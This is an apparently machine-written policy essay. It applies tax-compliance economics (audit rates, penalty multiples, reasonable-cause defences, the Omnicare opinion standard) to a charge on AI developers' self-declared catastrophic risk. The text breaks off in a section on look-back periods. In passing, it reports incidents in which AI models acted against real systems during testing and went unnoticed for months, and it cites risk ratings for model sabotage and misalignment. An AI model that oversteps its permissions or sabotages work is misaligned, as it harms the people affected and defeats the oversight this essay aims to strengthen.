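# Audit Rates and Misreporting Penalties for Self-Declared AI Risk: Lessons from Tax Compliance

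## Declared AI risk and the incentive to understate it

In a catastrophic risk declaration, an AI developer states how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or an AI system acting beyond human control. Rules in California, New York and the European Union already call for the largest developers to publish or file documents about such risks. No known jurisdiction charges developers based on the risk they declare. A charge proportional to declared risk would reward developers for making their models safer, but also for declaring less risk than their evidence supports.

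Tax authorities have the same problem with declared income. Economists have studied it formally since 1972, when Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published a model of how audits and penalties affect honest reporting. Much of that work, though not all, applies to designing or judging a charge on AI risk.

### What developers publish today

A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card with the results of its tests on that model. Risk reports are newer and broader. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all of the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and assesses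 the safeguards around them as well as their capabilities. Anthropic expects to publish a new one every three to six months.

AI companies' safety frameworks seldom contain a number on which a charge could be based. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, risk managers expect a company to state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from such industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. METR notes that two of the companies, xAI and Magic, rely on quantitative benchmarks, but there is no agreed way to convert a test score into a yearly probability of catastrophe.

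Risk reports come closer. Anthropic (2023), on a policy page it has since updated many times, describes them as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February verdicts are in words. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", as it did the risk of help with known chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and that from novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The August edition came closer to a formula. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), Anthropic defined misalignment risk as the total expected harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and split it into the probability of an event, the harm if it happens and the share of that harm left unmitigated. A risk charge would need the same arithmetic, but Anthropic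 filled in the terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

### How a charge would use the declaration

Let a developer report each year the probability that its models will cause a catastrophe in that year. This is its declared risk. The authority sets a figure for the harm such a catastrophe would do, and the two together give the bill:

risk charge = declared annual probability × assessed harm

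Suppose the authority assesses the harm at $20 billion. The evidence the developer holds when it files supports a probability of 1% (the supported estimate). An honest declaration would cost $200 million. The developer declares 0.2% instead and pays $40 million.

| | Honest declaration | Understated declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Supported estimate | 1% | 1% |
| Declared risk | 1% | 0.2% |
| Assessed harm | $20 billion | $20 billion |
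| Charge for the year | $200 million | $40 million |
| Charge avoided | none | $160 million |

The understatement is the 0.8-percentage-point gap between the supported estimate and the declared risk. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since a developer can understate risk deliberately, carelessly or by honest mistake.

A permit scheme would use the declaration similarly. If each permit covered $1 million of expected harm and cost $1 million, the developer in the example would need 200 permits but buy only 40, saving the same $160 million. If the authority had capped the number of permits, $160 million of expected harm would then fall outside the cap. An insurer that set premiums by declared risk would undercharge this developer and have to bear the shortfall or recover it from other customers.

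Understating risk reduces revenue, but it does more damage by undermining the charge's purpose, which is to give developers a financial reason to make their models safer. For an honest developer, a measure that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9% saves $20 million a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. A developer that can declare 0.2% regardless of its models' actual risk saves eight times as much without making them any safer.

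Today's verbal ratings would work poorly with the same formula. If "very low" meant a yearly probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, and "low" meant one between 0.1% and 1%, the charge would run from $2 million to $20 million for the lower rating and from $20 million to $200 million for the higher. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card for two models, changing the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. The error had no consequences, but under a charge it could have changed the amount owed by a factor of ten. Ratings can also include comparisons that the formula cannot use. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, put the risk at very low but higher than for earlier models.

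### Why the developer knows more than the authority

The company that builds a model produces most of the evidence about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 records that the company ran most of the evaluations itself, with outside testers adding to them. Some models stay inside the company. In August 2026, Anthropic had one, known only as "Model 2", that it had no current plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

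*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended that policymakers establish ways to verify safety claims and risk assessments independently. Outside access has grown since then. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. But this arrangement was voluntary, and an authority levying a charge could hardly depend on the goodwill of the firms it was charging.

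The developer doesn't know everything either. The office of US Rep. Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about incidents in which its models had acted against real systems during testing. According to Anthropic, the earliest took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A declaration filed in May could have omitted those incidents without anyone at the company lying.

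### What a developer gains by understating

The lower charge is the easiest gain to count, but it may not be the largest. Under their own frameworks, companies take on duties when they judge a model to be dangerous. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. As a model approaches a threshold, the company is supposed to tighten its security and its controls on use, and nine policies also describe conditions for halting deployment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. A company avoids all of these duties if it assesses its model as below the threshold. The incentive to understate risk has perhaps weakened a little, because four leading companies have since diluted or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, according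 to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Understating risk can also help a developer avoid delays. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. A developer that expected a new model to earn $500 million a month would lose more from a two-week delay than the $160 million it could save on the charge in the running example. A penalty that only recovered the unpaid charge would let the developer keep what it gained by avoiding the delay.

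Developers also have a reputational reason to understate risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes grades for nine AI companies, which in July 2026 ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Customers, investors and regulators read such ratings. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) expect developers to be reluctant to reveal test results that point to weak safeguards. Confidential filing would spare developers the publicity, but the regulator could still find their practices inadequate.

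They also relay a concern that pressure to disclose may discourage a company from examining itself too closely. This is a problem for a risk charge because a developer that skips a worrying test has less evidence of risk, so its supported estimate may stay low.

### Reasons to declare honestly, and to overstate

Charnock and colleagues think developers face "only weak incentives to mislead" in reports on their internal models. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce risk. Together, the framework and reports create a written record that regulators can use against a company if its safety claims later prove incomplete or misleading.

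The argument has some force where outsiders can test the record. METR tested Anthropic's February risk report using non-public material that Anthropic supplied, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". METR had not shown that the risk was higher, but a developer that expects such a review has a reason to be careful. The record protects much less where nobody can check it, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could then understate its risks. They were also writing about disclosure that carries no charge per unit of risk. With $160 million a year at stake, incentives to understate that are weak today might not stay weak.

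Recent conduct offers some support for the hopeful view. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor exchanges over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, and it revised its February verdict for the worse, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". In thezvi's reading, its own arguments still supported the lower rating, but it chose the higher one out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. He was impressed by the candour, presuming that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". An authority would want firmer assurance than that. One developer's candour when a higher rating carried no charge is also weak evidence of how a dozen developers would behave if it did.

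A developer may declare too much risk out of caution. Vanity or salesmanship could also be a motive, since a model described as dangerous sounds powerful. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* (2026) reports the cynical view that Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos models helped its market positioning, though it offers no evidence of intent. Credit for transparency also encourages higher declarations, and Anthropic owes its first place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking partly to what it discloses. A charge on declared risk would make overstatement more expensive whatever the motive. In the running example, each extra tenth of a percentage point costs $20 million. Heavy penalties for understatement would encourage overstatement, and a developer unsure of its own figure might declare a higher one and pay the extra charge to be safe.

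### The parallel with income tax, and where it fails

Taxpayers report their own income, know more about it than the tax office does, and owe more tax the more they report. The tax office cannot examine every return in depth, so it audits some and relies on penalties to deter the other taxpayers from underreporting. In a charge based on self-declared AI risk, the declared risk corresponds to reported income and the supported estimate to true income. The authority therefore faces the same questions as a tax office: how many declarations to audit, how good its auditors are at finding and proving an understatement, and how much a developer should pay when one is detected.

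Income, though, is money that someone has received. Employers and banks keep records of it, and an auditor who finds an undeclared account has found the missing money. There is no comparable record of a probability, and outcomes are weak evidence of it. The chance of a year without catastrophe is 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and 99.8% if the risk is 0.2%. Ten such years in a row are not much more informative, since their chances are about 90% and 98%. Even a catastrophe would not prove the lower figure false, because events with a one in 500 chance do happen. The authority therefore has to work from the evidence that the developer held when it filed.

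The small number of filers is another difficulty. A tax office with millions of returns can audit a random sample to learn how much people typically hide, then use the results to pick out suspicious returns. Twelve developers are too few for this. At an audit rate of 5% a year, the authority would examine one declaration in depth about every 20 months across the whole industry. However, an authority with enough skilled staff could examine all twelve developers every year, which no income tax office could do for all its filers.

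Finally, tax evasion deprives the treasury of money but leaves the courts intact, while the courts may not survive the kind of catastrophe a risk charge is based on. Damages of $20 billion could exceed everything a developer owns, making it what lawyers call judgment-proof, or unable to pay a judgment in full. A worse catastrophe could destroy the company, the authority and the courts. A developer that expects to be bankrupt or beyond reach after a catastrophe has little reason to fear a penalty due only then, so the authority must be able to detect and punish an understatement in years without a catastrophe.

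## Decide what makes a declared probability false

Penalizing understatement requires a rule for telling a false declaration from an unlucky one. Catastrophes are too rare for regulators to do this by comparing declared probabilities with events. Bank supervisors can check banks' forecasts of trading risk this way because every trading day brings a new result.

### How little outcomes prove

Suppose the authority wants to know whether a yearly risk is 1% or 0.2%. It can compare how probable the record so far would be under each figure. Twelve developers would take a little over eight years to accumulate a hundred developer-years. The probability of no catastrophe in that time is 0.99^100, or about 37%, if the risk is 1%, and 0.998^100, or about 82%, if it is 0.2%. A record without a catastrophe is therefore only about 2.2 times as probable under the lower figure.

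| Record | Probability if the annual risk is 1% | Probability if it is 0.2% | Figure favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 developer-years, no catastrophe | 37% | 82% | 0.2%, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 370 developer-years, no catastrophe | 2.4% | 48% | 0.2%, by about 20 to 1 |
| A catastrophe in one developer-year | 1% | 0.2% | 1%, by 5 to 1 |

The twelve developers would need about 31 years without a catastrophe to produce odds of 20 to 1, and by then the models in the first declarations would be long out of use. The calculation also treats every developer and every year as equally risky, which is surely wrong. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but if the authority had thought the two figures equally likely, it would still have to allow a one-in-six chance that 0.2% was right. About 200 developer-years without a catastrophe would cancel out that evidence.

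Even a very long record would not settle whether a penalty is due, because it is evidence of how dangerous the models were, while a declaration counts as an understatement only if it was too low given the evidence at filing. If the danger came from something nobody had thought to test for, the actual risk could have been 1% when the evidence supported 0.2%. Later evidence may justify recalculating the charge, but it cannot make the original declaration false.

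### When an opinion misleads

A declared probability is an opinion, and American securities law has already addressed when an opinion can be false. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the question in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing-home residents, wrote in the registration statement it filed before selling shares that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares argued that the statement was false. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue, without proving intent to deceive, over an untrue statement of fact or the omission of a fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading.

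The Court held that a statement of opinion is an untrue statement of fact if the speaker does not hold the opinion, or if the statement contains a false supporting fact. A sincere opinion does not become untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. In the Court's example, a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture because they use a patented technology. If there is no such technology, her statement is false even if her belief is sincere.

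An opinion can also mislead if the speaker omits facts about how they reached it. When a company calls its conduct lawful, investors expect that it made some real legal inquiry and that the opinion "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time". The supported estimate is much the same idea applied to a probability.

A company does not have to mention every contrary fact. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, leaving out the doubt does not mislead, even if the junior lawyer proves right. However, the Court thought a reasonable person would assume more investigation behind a precise claim, such as "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse", than behind a claim to have enough stock. By the same reasoning, a developer that declares a probability of 0.2% implies more investigation than one that writes "very low".

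Justice Scalia agreed with the result but not with the test for omissions. He argued that anyone who relies on an expert relies on the expert's own view of how much investigation is enough. Under an objective test, investors could attack any opinion that proved wrong by calling the investigation behind it inadequate. He did accept a presumption that items the law requires in a filing were properly researched. A declared risk would be such an item, but his examples were cash on hand and shares outstanding, which managers can count. His objection is stronger for AI risk, where experts disagree about what an adequate investigation would be. An authority can largely answer it by publishing the minimum investigation required before anyone files.

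*Omnicare* interprets only one section of a securities statute, so a legislature that wanted the same principles to apply to a risk charge would have to write them into the law.

### Four tests for the day of filing

The authority could check whether a declaration states false facts, omits evidence, departs from a prescribed method or conflicts with the figure the developer uses internally. Any of these would be a fault, but the authority must still work out the supported estimate to calculate the charge the developer owes.

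A declaration is easiest to prove false when it misreports facts. A developer would list test results and incidents in support of its figure, and an auditor would compare them with the original logs. Suppose the developer reports that a model completed 3 of the 40 steps in a bioweapons exercise, and the logs show 19. The declaration is then false, no matter what probability anyone would infer from the score. The authority needs full transcripts, a record of which version of the model took each test, and an incident register showing when staff made each entry. On filing day the developer should also deposit a digital fingerprint of these files, a short code that will no longer match them if someone edits them.

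A developer can get around this check by reporting facts that are true but uninformative. If it tests a model with poor prompts or too little computing time, it can truthfully report a low score. An incident count is also accurate, in a way, if nobody has searched the logs, and Anthropic's own testing incidents went unnoticed for about three months. The form should therefore require developers to state how hard the testers tried and when staff last searched for incidents, both of which are facts the authority can check.

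To look for omitted evidence, the authority would also need an index of every evaluation that staff started (including abandoned ones), outside testers' reports, and written dissents. A charge makes it fairly easy to define which omissions count, since the authority could require disclosure of anything likely to change the yearly bill by, say, $20 million. That threshold would usually exclude one junior researcher's hunch but include a failed safeguard test.

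A developer's simplest way to avoid reporting a worrying test result is to skip the test, so the authority needs a list of compulsory tests. A developer could also keep its doubts out of writing, bury a bad result in thousands of pages, or route it through lawyers and claim that it is confidential legal advice. Tax examiners are familiar with this last tactic. Under *Return Related Penalties* (2026), the US Internal Revenue Service's penalty handbook, a taxpayer who claims to have relied on an adviser's opinion but refuses to produce it has that position rejected as unverifiable.

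The best model for a prescribed method is the tax treatment of prices between companies in the same group, which no market sets. Under the U.S. Internal Revenue Code, a company whose prices undergo a large correction still owes the extra tax, but it avoids the penalty if it reasonably used a method specified in the regulations, had documents to show this when it filed, and hands them over within 30 days of a request. A company that used another method must also show that its method was likely to produce a price that clearly reflected its income, and that none of the specified methods was.

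An AI authority would have to prescribe which tests to run, how to turn the results into probabilities and how to combine experts' estimates when they disagree. In the running example, the method of combining estimates could decide the case. Suppose three forecasters on the developer's staff put the annual risk at 0.1%, 0.2% and 2.7%. Their median is 0.2% and their mean is 1%. The charge is meant to equal expected harm, so the mean is the right figure, but a developer could defend the median in good faith if the rules did not specify which to use.

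Experts have not yet agreed on how to convert test scores into a yearly probability, so any method prescribed now would be partly arbitrary. Developers could train their models to do well on the tests it listed. They could also file a low figure that the method allowed while believing the risk to be much higher.

Comparing a declared probability with the developer's internal figures can help show whether the developer believes it. A developer that tells its board the risk is 1% and tells the authority it is 0.2% probably does not believe its own declaration. The relevant records are board papers, release decisions, insurance applications, documents for investors and the assumptions behind security budgets. The figures may differ for legitimate reasons, since the board's may cover several years, a wider range of harms or a deliberately pessimistic case. The developer should have to reconcile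 them in writing.

A developer can evade a comparison between its declared and internal probabilities by having no internal number, only words such as "low". To prevent this, the authority could require the executive who approves each release to sign a probability defined in the same way as the declared risk. A determined developer might then use a false figure, such as 0.2%, everywhere, but it would be planning its own security around a number it thought was wrong.

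A mismatch is a reason to open an audit. Once the auditors have established an understatement, the mismatch is also good evidence that it was deliberate. But a mismatch alone does not establish or measure an understatement. The U.S. Supreme Court would not impose liability on a speaker who disbelieved an opinion that turned out to be correct. Similarly, if the developer told its board 1% but the evidence supported only 0.2%, the developer avoided no charge.

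### How tax law penalises bad estimates

Tax authorities often have to judge estimates of value, such as when someone inherits untraded shares in a family company. The U.S. Code bases the penalty on how far the reported figure is from the correct one. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax for a "substantial" misstatement and 40% for a "gross" one. The IRS handbook, revised in June 2026, lists the same rates.

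| Estimate | 20% penalty if the reported figure is | 40% penalty if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Property value on an income tax return | 150% or more of the correct value | 200% or more |
| Price between related companies | 200% or more, or 50% or less | 400% or more, or 25% or less |
| Pension liabilities | 200% or more | 400% or more |
| Property value on an estate or gift tax return | 65% or less | 40% or less |

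Small errors are exempt. The unpaid tax must exceed $5,000 for estate and gift valuations, for example, and $10,000 for most corporations' property valuations.

The estate and gift rule is the closest parallel to a risk charge, since the taxpayer gains by reporting too low a value. In one of the handbook's examples, an estate reported shares at $80,000 when the correct value was $330,000. The reported value was 24% of the correct one, which counts as a gross misstatement. The developer in the running example declared 20% of its supported estimate, so the same rule would add a penalty of 40% of $160 million, or $64 million.

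Ratio thresholds work better for property values than for probabilities. The three forecasters above differ by a factor of 27, and an honest developer could easily declare less than 40% of an auditor's figure. Ratios also magnify trivial gaps when risks are very low. A developer that declared 0.001% when the evidence supported 0.003% would have made a "gross" error worth $400,000. An authority that adopted these thresholds would need a much higher minimum than $5,000, and a defence for developers that had done the work properly.

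US tax law has such a defence, called reasonable cause and good faith. Under the IRS (2014) regulation, the most important factor is generally the taxpayer's effort to work out the right amount. An appraiser's valuation is not enough by itself, because the method, the assumptions and the appraiser's ties to the taxpayer also count. Professional advice is no defence if the taxpayer withheld a fact that it should have known was relevant. A company usually has a defence if one of its divisions got figures wrong by accident, provided the company had reasonable controls to catch such errors. In one of the regulation's examples, a man who leaves his tax return until the last day and fills it with mistakes gets no defence, even though some of the mistakes are against his own interest and he was clearly not trying to cheat.

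An outside assessment of an AI model should get the same scrutiny as an appraisal. It would deserve little weight if the developer chose the assumptions or withheld the worst test results. The IRS can penalise an appraiser for a substantially misstated valuation if the appraiser should have known that a taxpayer would use it in a return. A similar rule would give risk assessors a reason to resist pressure from the developers who pay them.

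Under the handbook, taxpayers who grossly overvalue property they give to charity cannot use the defence at all. That rule would be too harsh for AI risk, at least until most experts accept a method for estimating it.

Fraud carries a larger penalty and is harder to prove. The IRS must show by clear and convincing evidence that the taxpayer intended to evade tax, and an honest difference of opinion does not qualify. Direct proof of intent is rare, so examiners look for signs such as false documents, destroyed records or two sets of books. Under the U.S. Code's *Imposition of fraud penalty* (2022), the penalty is 75% of the unpaid tax that is due to fraud. If the IRS proves that any part of the unpaid tax is due to fraud, all of it is treated that way except for any part the taxpayer can show is not.

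This last rule would be useful for a declaration that adds up several dangers. Suppose 0.5 points of the 0.8-point understatement came from a hidden bioweapons result and 0.3 points from a mistake about cyberattacks. If the developer could prove that the mistake was honest, the fraud penalty would be 75% of $100 million, or $75 million. Otherwise it would be 75% of the full $160 million, or $120 million.

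### From honest error to fraud

*Penalties for Inaccuracies*, from the compliance handbook of the British tax authority, HMRC, sorts errors by the taxpayer's conduct. An error made despite reasonable care brings no penalty. Otherwise, if the taxpayer discloses the error only when prompted, the penalty is 15–30% of the lost revenue for a careless error, 35–70% for a deliberate one, and 50–100% for one that was deliberate and concealed. The minimums are lower for taxpayers who disclose unprompted.

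The table applies both countries' rates to three versions of the running example. In each, the developer owes the missing $160 million on top of any penalty.

| What the developer did | Finding | US penalty | UK penalty, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran every required test, but a data fault that its reasonable controls missed dropped one team's results | Honest error | None | None |
| Copied last year's figure without looking at the new model's results | Negligence | $32 million, or $64 million under the estate-tax threshold | $24–48 million |
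| Planned its security around 1%, filed 0.2% and removed the memo from the evidence index | Fraud | $120 million | $80–160 million |

The two systems differ most in how they penalize conduct between negligence and fraud. Suppose the prescribed method requires the mean of the forecasts, and the developer knowingly files the median but leaves all three forecasts in the record. The IRS has a single 20% rate for careless, reckless and intentional disregard of a rule, so the basic penalty would be $32 million. HMRC would probably call the error deliberate but not concealed, and charge $56–112 million. HMRC's scale would work better for a risk charge, because developers will often know which rule they are breaking.

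In the United States, a taxpayer with a reasonable basis for their position and adequate records can avoid the penalty for disregarding a rule by disclosing the position on a form attached to the return. A developer that thought the prescribed method exaggerated its risk could likewise file the lower figure, show the higher one beside it and explain the difference. The authority might still collect the $160 million, but it would have no grounds to penalize the developer for deception.

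The burden of proof could also follow tax practice. The developer should have to prove reasonable cause, because it holds the records of its own efforts, while the authority should have to prove fraud.

### Whether penalties teach firms to say less

California's AI law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. One criticism is that this ban makes silence safest, particularly for a company whose honest view is unpopular. Omnicare similarly argued that companies facing unpredictable liability would stop giving opinions, depriving investors of useful information.

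The U.S. Supreme Court was not persuaded, because it saw no sign that liability for misleading facts had silenced companies or that the older common-law rules on opinions had silenced merchants. It reasoned that companies selling shares want to talk and can protect themselves by explaining the basis for an opinion or admitting how tentative it is. It did not object to discouraging misleading opinions.

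The argument about sellers does not apply well to AI developers. A company issuing shares has to persuade people to buy them, but an AI developer can sell its product without discussing catastrophe. A duty to declare specified items is a better answer, and section 11 contains such a duty, because leaving out a required fact is grounds for a suit. If the form requires a probability, the compulsory test results, an incident count and the range of staff estimates, leaving any of them blank is a violation. Vague wording would not help the developer much either, because the bill depends on the number.

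The duty covers only the form. Developers could still say nothing in interviews, blog posts and voluntary research papers, and the comparison with internal figures could make silence more tempting. If an executive guesses 5% on a podcast, the authority could compare that with a declared 0.2%. The authority could reduce the temptation to stay silent by treating public remarks as a reason to ask questions and never as proof of an internal estimate. Developers would probably still say less in public than they do now, which would leave the public less informed.

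It would be worse if employees stopped recording their concerns, since auditors depend on what they write down. If every worried email could turn an honest error into a fraud case, managers would discourage such emails. The Court's example of the six senior lawyers and the junior one suggests a remedy. The authority could state in its rules that a recorded dissent does not make a declaration false if the developer considered it and wrote down why it disagreed, and that deleting the dissent counts as concealment.

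## Set the audit rate and the penalty together

An authority that can prove an understatement must still decide how often to audit and how large a penalty to impose. These decisions depend on each other, because a modest penalty may be enough to keep a developer honest if it expects an audit every year but will hardly deter one that expects an audit every twenty years. Economists have worked out this trade-off for income tax, and most of the algebra also applies to a risk charge.

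### The taxpayer's gamble

In Allingham and Sandmo's 1972 model, a taxpayer has a true income W, declares an amount X and pays tax on it at the rate t. With probability p, the tax office discovers the true income and charges the undeclared part, W − X, at a penalty rate π, which is higher than t. The taxpayer therefore ends the year with one of two incomes:

income if undetected: Y = W − tX

income if detected: Z = W − tX − π(W − X)

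Suppose the income is $100,000, the tax rate 30% and the penalty rate 60%. An honest taxpayer keeps $70,000. One who hides $20,000 keeps $76,000 if undetected and $64,000 if detected.

The taxpayer chooses X to make expected utility as large as possible. Utility, U, is the value a person places on an income, and expected utility weights the two outcomes by their probabilities:

E[U] = (1 − p) × U(Y) + p × U(Z)

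Declaring one more dollar costs t if the tax office would have missed it and saves π − t if the office would have found it. At the best choice of X, the expected cost and the expected saving balance. This is the first-order condition:

(1 − p) × t × U′(Y) = p × (π − t) × U′(Z)

U′ is marginal utility, the value of one extra dollar at a given income. Risk-averse people value an extra dollar more when they are poorer, so they give more weight to the bad outcome and hide less.

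To see whether the taxpayer will evade at all, start from full honesty, where X = W. The two incomes are then equal and the marginal utilities cancel. Hiding the first dollar pays if (1 − p) × t is greater than p × (π − t), which simplifies to:

p × π < t

Evasion pays only when the expected penalty rate is below the tax rate. In the example, this requires a detection probability below 50%. At 5%, hiding a dollar saves 30 cents in tax and costs an average of 3 cents in penalties. Risk aversion limits how much the taxpayer hides but does not change this threshold, because a very small gamble carries almost no risk. Real taxpayers comply far more than this arithmetic predicts, partly because employers and banks report so much of their income.

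Allingham and Sandmo set the penalty as a percentage of the undeclared income. In 1974 Shlomo Yitzhaki set it instead as a percentage of the tax evaded, as many countries do. If F is the total a detected taxpayer pays per dollar of evaded tax, the income if detected becomes W − tX − F × t × (W − X), and evasion pays only when p × F < 1. This condition doesn't depend on the tax rate, because a higher rate raises the gain from evasion and the penalty in the same proportion.

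A risk charge needs Yitzhaki's version because the charge's rate is likely to change. At an assessed harm of $20 billion, each percentage point of declared risk costs $200 million. Suppose the law fixed the total payment for a detected understatement at $1 billion per point. The developer in the running example, which hides 0.8 points to save $160 million, would owe $800 million if detected. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected payment is $160 million, so on average the developer gains nothing by understating. If the authority then raised the assessed harm to $50 billion to make developers more careful, the same understatement would save $400 million for the same expected payment, and lying would become profitable.

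A flat fine is worse still. If a developer caught understating its risk owed the missing charge plus $100 million, a 20% detection probability would deter only understatements that saved less than $25 million. Above that amount, the developer's expected gain would grow with the size of the understatement.

### The deterrence condition

A large company is closer to risk-neutral than a household is, because its investors can spread their money over many firms. A risk-neutral developer compares expected costs and ignores the spread of outcomes. Let s be its supported estimate, r its declared risk, H the assessed harm, d the detection probability and m the penalty multiple, which covers everything a detected developer pays, back charge included. Then:

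cost of declaring honestly = s × H

expected cost of understating = r × H + d × m × (s − r) × H

Subtracting r × H from both leaves (s − r) × H, the charge avoided, on the honest side and d × m times the same amount on the other. Understating does not pay if:

d × m ≥ 1

This is the deterrence condition. For the running example, where the charge avoided is $160 million, it gives the following minimum payments.

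| Detection probability | Penalty multiple needed | Total payment | Part above the $160 million back charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $320 million | $160 million |
| 20% | 5 | $800 million | $640 million |
| 10% | 10 | $1.6 billion | $1.44 billion |
| 5% | 20 | $3.2 billion | $3.04 billion |
| 1% | 100 | $16 billion | $15.84 billion |

Ordinary tax penalties would meet this condition only at very high detection rates. The US penalty of 20% for negligence makes the multiple 1.2, which deters a risk-neutral firm only if the detection probability is at least 83%. The minimum probability is 57% for the 75% US fraud penalty and 50% for HMRC's maximum penalty for a deliberate and concealed error, which is 100% of the lost revenue.

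The payments in the table are minimums. A developer at exactly d × m = 1 is indifferent between honesty and lying, and it may think detection is less likely than the authority does. It may also gain more from lying than the charge it avoids. If understating avoids the two-week release delay described earlier, which would permanently lose the developer about $250 million in sales, the total gain is about $410 million. At a 20% detection probability, the payment would have to be $2.05 billion, nearly 13 times the charge avoided.

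*Efficient Environmental Policy with Imperfect Compliance* (Sandmo, 2002) points out a consequence of this condition when it applies the tax model to firms that report their own taxable pollution. If neither the detection probability nor the penalty per unit depends on how much a firm hides, the firm reports either everything or nothing. A developer in that position would declare zero, not 0.2%. It would stop at 0.2% only if hiding more raised its chance of detection or the penalty on each further unit.

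### Audit rate and audit quality

Auditors can miss the evidence of an understatement, or find it and fail to prove the case, so auditing every developer may not catch every understatement. In *Optimal Enforcement Policy and Firms' Emissions and Compliance with Environmental Taxes*, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2004) separate the probability of an audit from the probability that the audit identifies a firm's true emissions. The probability of identification varies with the pollutant, since some pollutants stay in the environment longer or are easier to trace to one firm. For AI developers, it would similarly depend on how complete their test logs are.

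Punishment is a further hurdle. In the model of Stranlund (2010), in *Should We Impose Emissions Taxes That Firms Evade?*, a regulator that finds a violation may have to take it to court and may lose. A firm complies only if the tax rate is no higher than the audit probability times the sanction probability times the fine per unit. For a risk charge, the detection probability therefore has three parts:

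d = audit rate × chance the audit finds the understatement × chance the authority proves it

Suppose the authority audits all twelve developers every year, finds half of the understatements and proves 40% of those it finds. The detection probability is then 20%, so the multiple must be 5. If it audited only half of the developers each year, the multiple would have to be 10. Raising its success rate in court from 40% to 80% would bring the multiple back to 5.

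The penalty multiple must also account for legal defences. If one deliberate understater in three escapes by persuading a tribunal that it took reasonable care, the multiple must rise by half to keep the same deterrence. Stranlund concludes that clearly stated, automatic sanctions deter more cheaply than leaving each case to a court. An authority could not make the finding of fault automatic, for the same reasons that false probabilities are hard to define, but it could use a formula to set the penalty for each finding.

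An audit may also find only part of what a developer hid. Rablen (2014), in *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness*, models this by defining effectiveness as the share of evaded tax that an audit uncovers. Evasion pays if the audit probability times the effectiveness times the fine rate is below 1. If the effectiveness times the fine rate is below 1, evasion pays even when an audit is certain. Suppose an auditor detects the fraud but finds only half of the 0.8-point understatement, and the developer pays 1.75 times the charge on that half. The developer pays $140 million after avoiding $160 million, so it still gains $20 million.

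With a fixed budget, an authority must choose between many shallow audits and a few deep ones. Rablen assumes diminishing returns, so the first hours of an audit uncover the most. The product of audit probability and effectiveness is then highest when the authority audits everyone. This assumption suits tax returns, but probably not AI models. An auditor must gain access to a model, learn how its safeguards work and rerun dangerous-capability tests before finding anything that the developer carefully hid. An auditor who spends a month at each of twelve companies might therefore find nothing, but might find a good deal by spending three months at each of four.

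Rablen also found that an authority that tries to maximise revenue carries out more audits, and shallower ones, than would maximise voluntary compliance, because it profits from the evasion it catches. The legislature should therefore judge an AI authority by how honest declarations are rather than by the penalties it collects.

### Delay and look-back

A penalty that arrives late deters less. If a developer's investors expect a return of 10% a year, $800 million payable in five years is worth about $497 million to them today. At a 20% detection probability, the expected cost is then $99 million, well below the $160 million saved. To make the expected cost match the saving, the authority would have to demand nearly $1.3 billion, or charge interest on the whole payment at close to the developer's cost of capital. Interest at the government's borrowing rate would be too low, because it would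 in effect give the developer a cheap loan. Delay also gives a company time to fail or pay out its cash before it has to pay the penalty.

A look-back period increases deterrence by giving the authority several chances to examine each declaration. Suppose the authority has a chance d of detecting an understatement in the year of filing and in each of the next five years. The probability that it detects the understatement at least once is 1 − (1 − d)^6.

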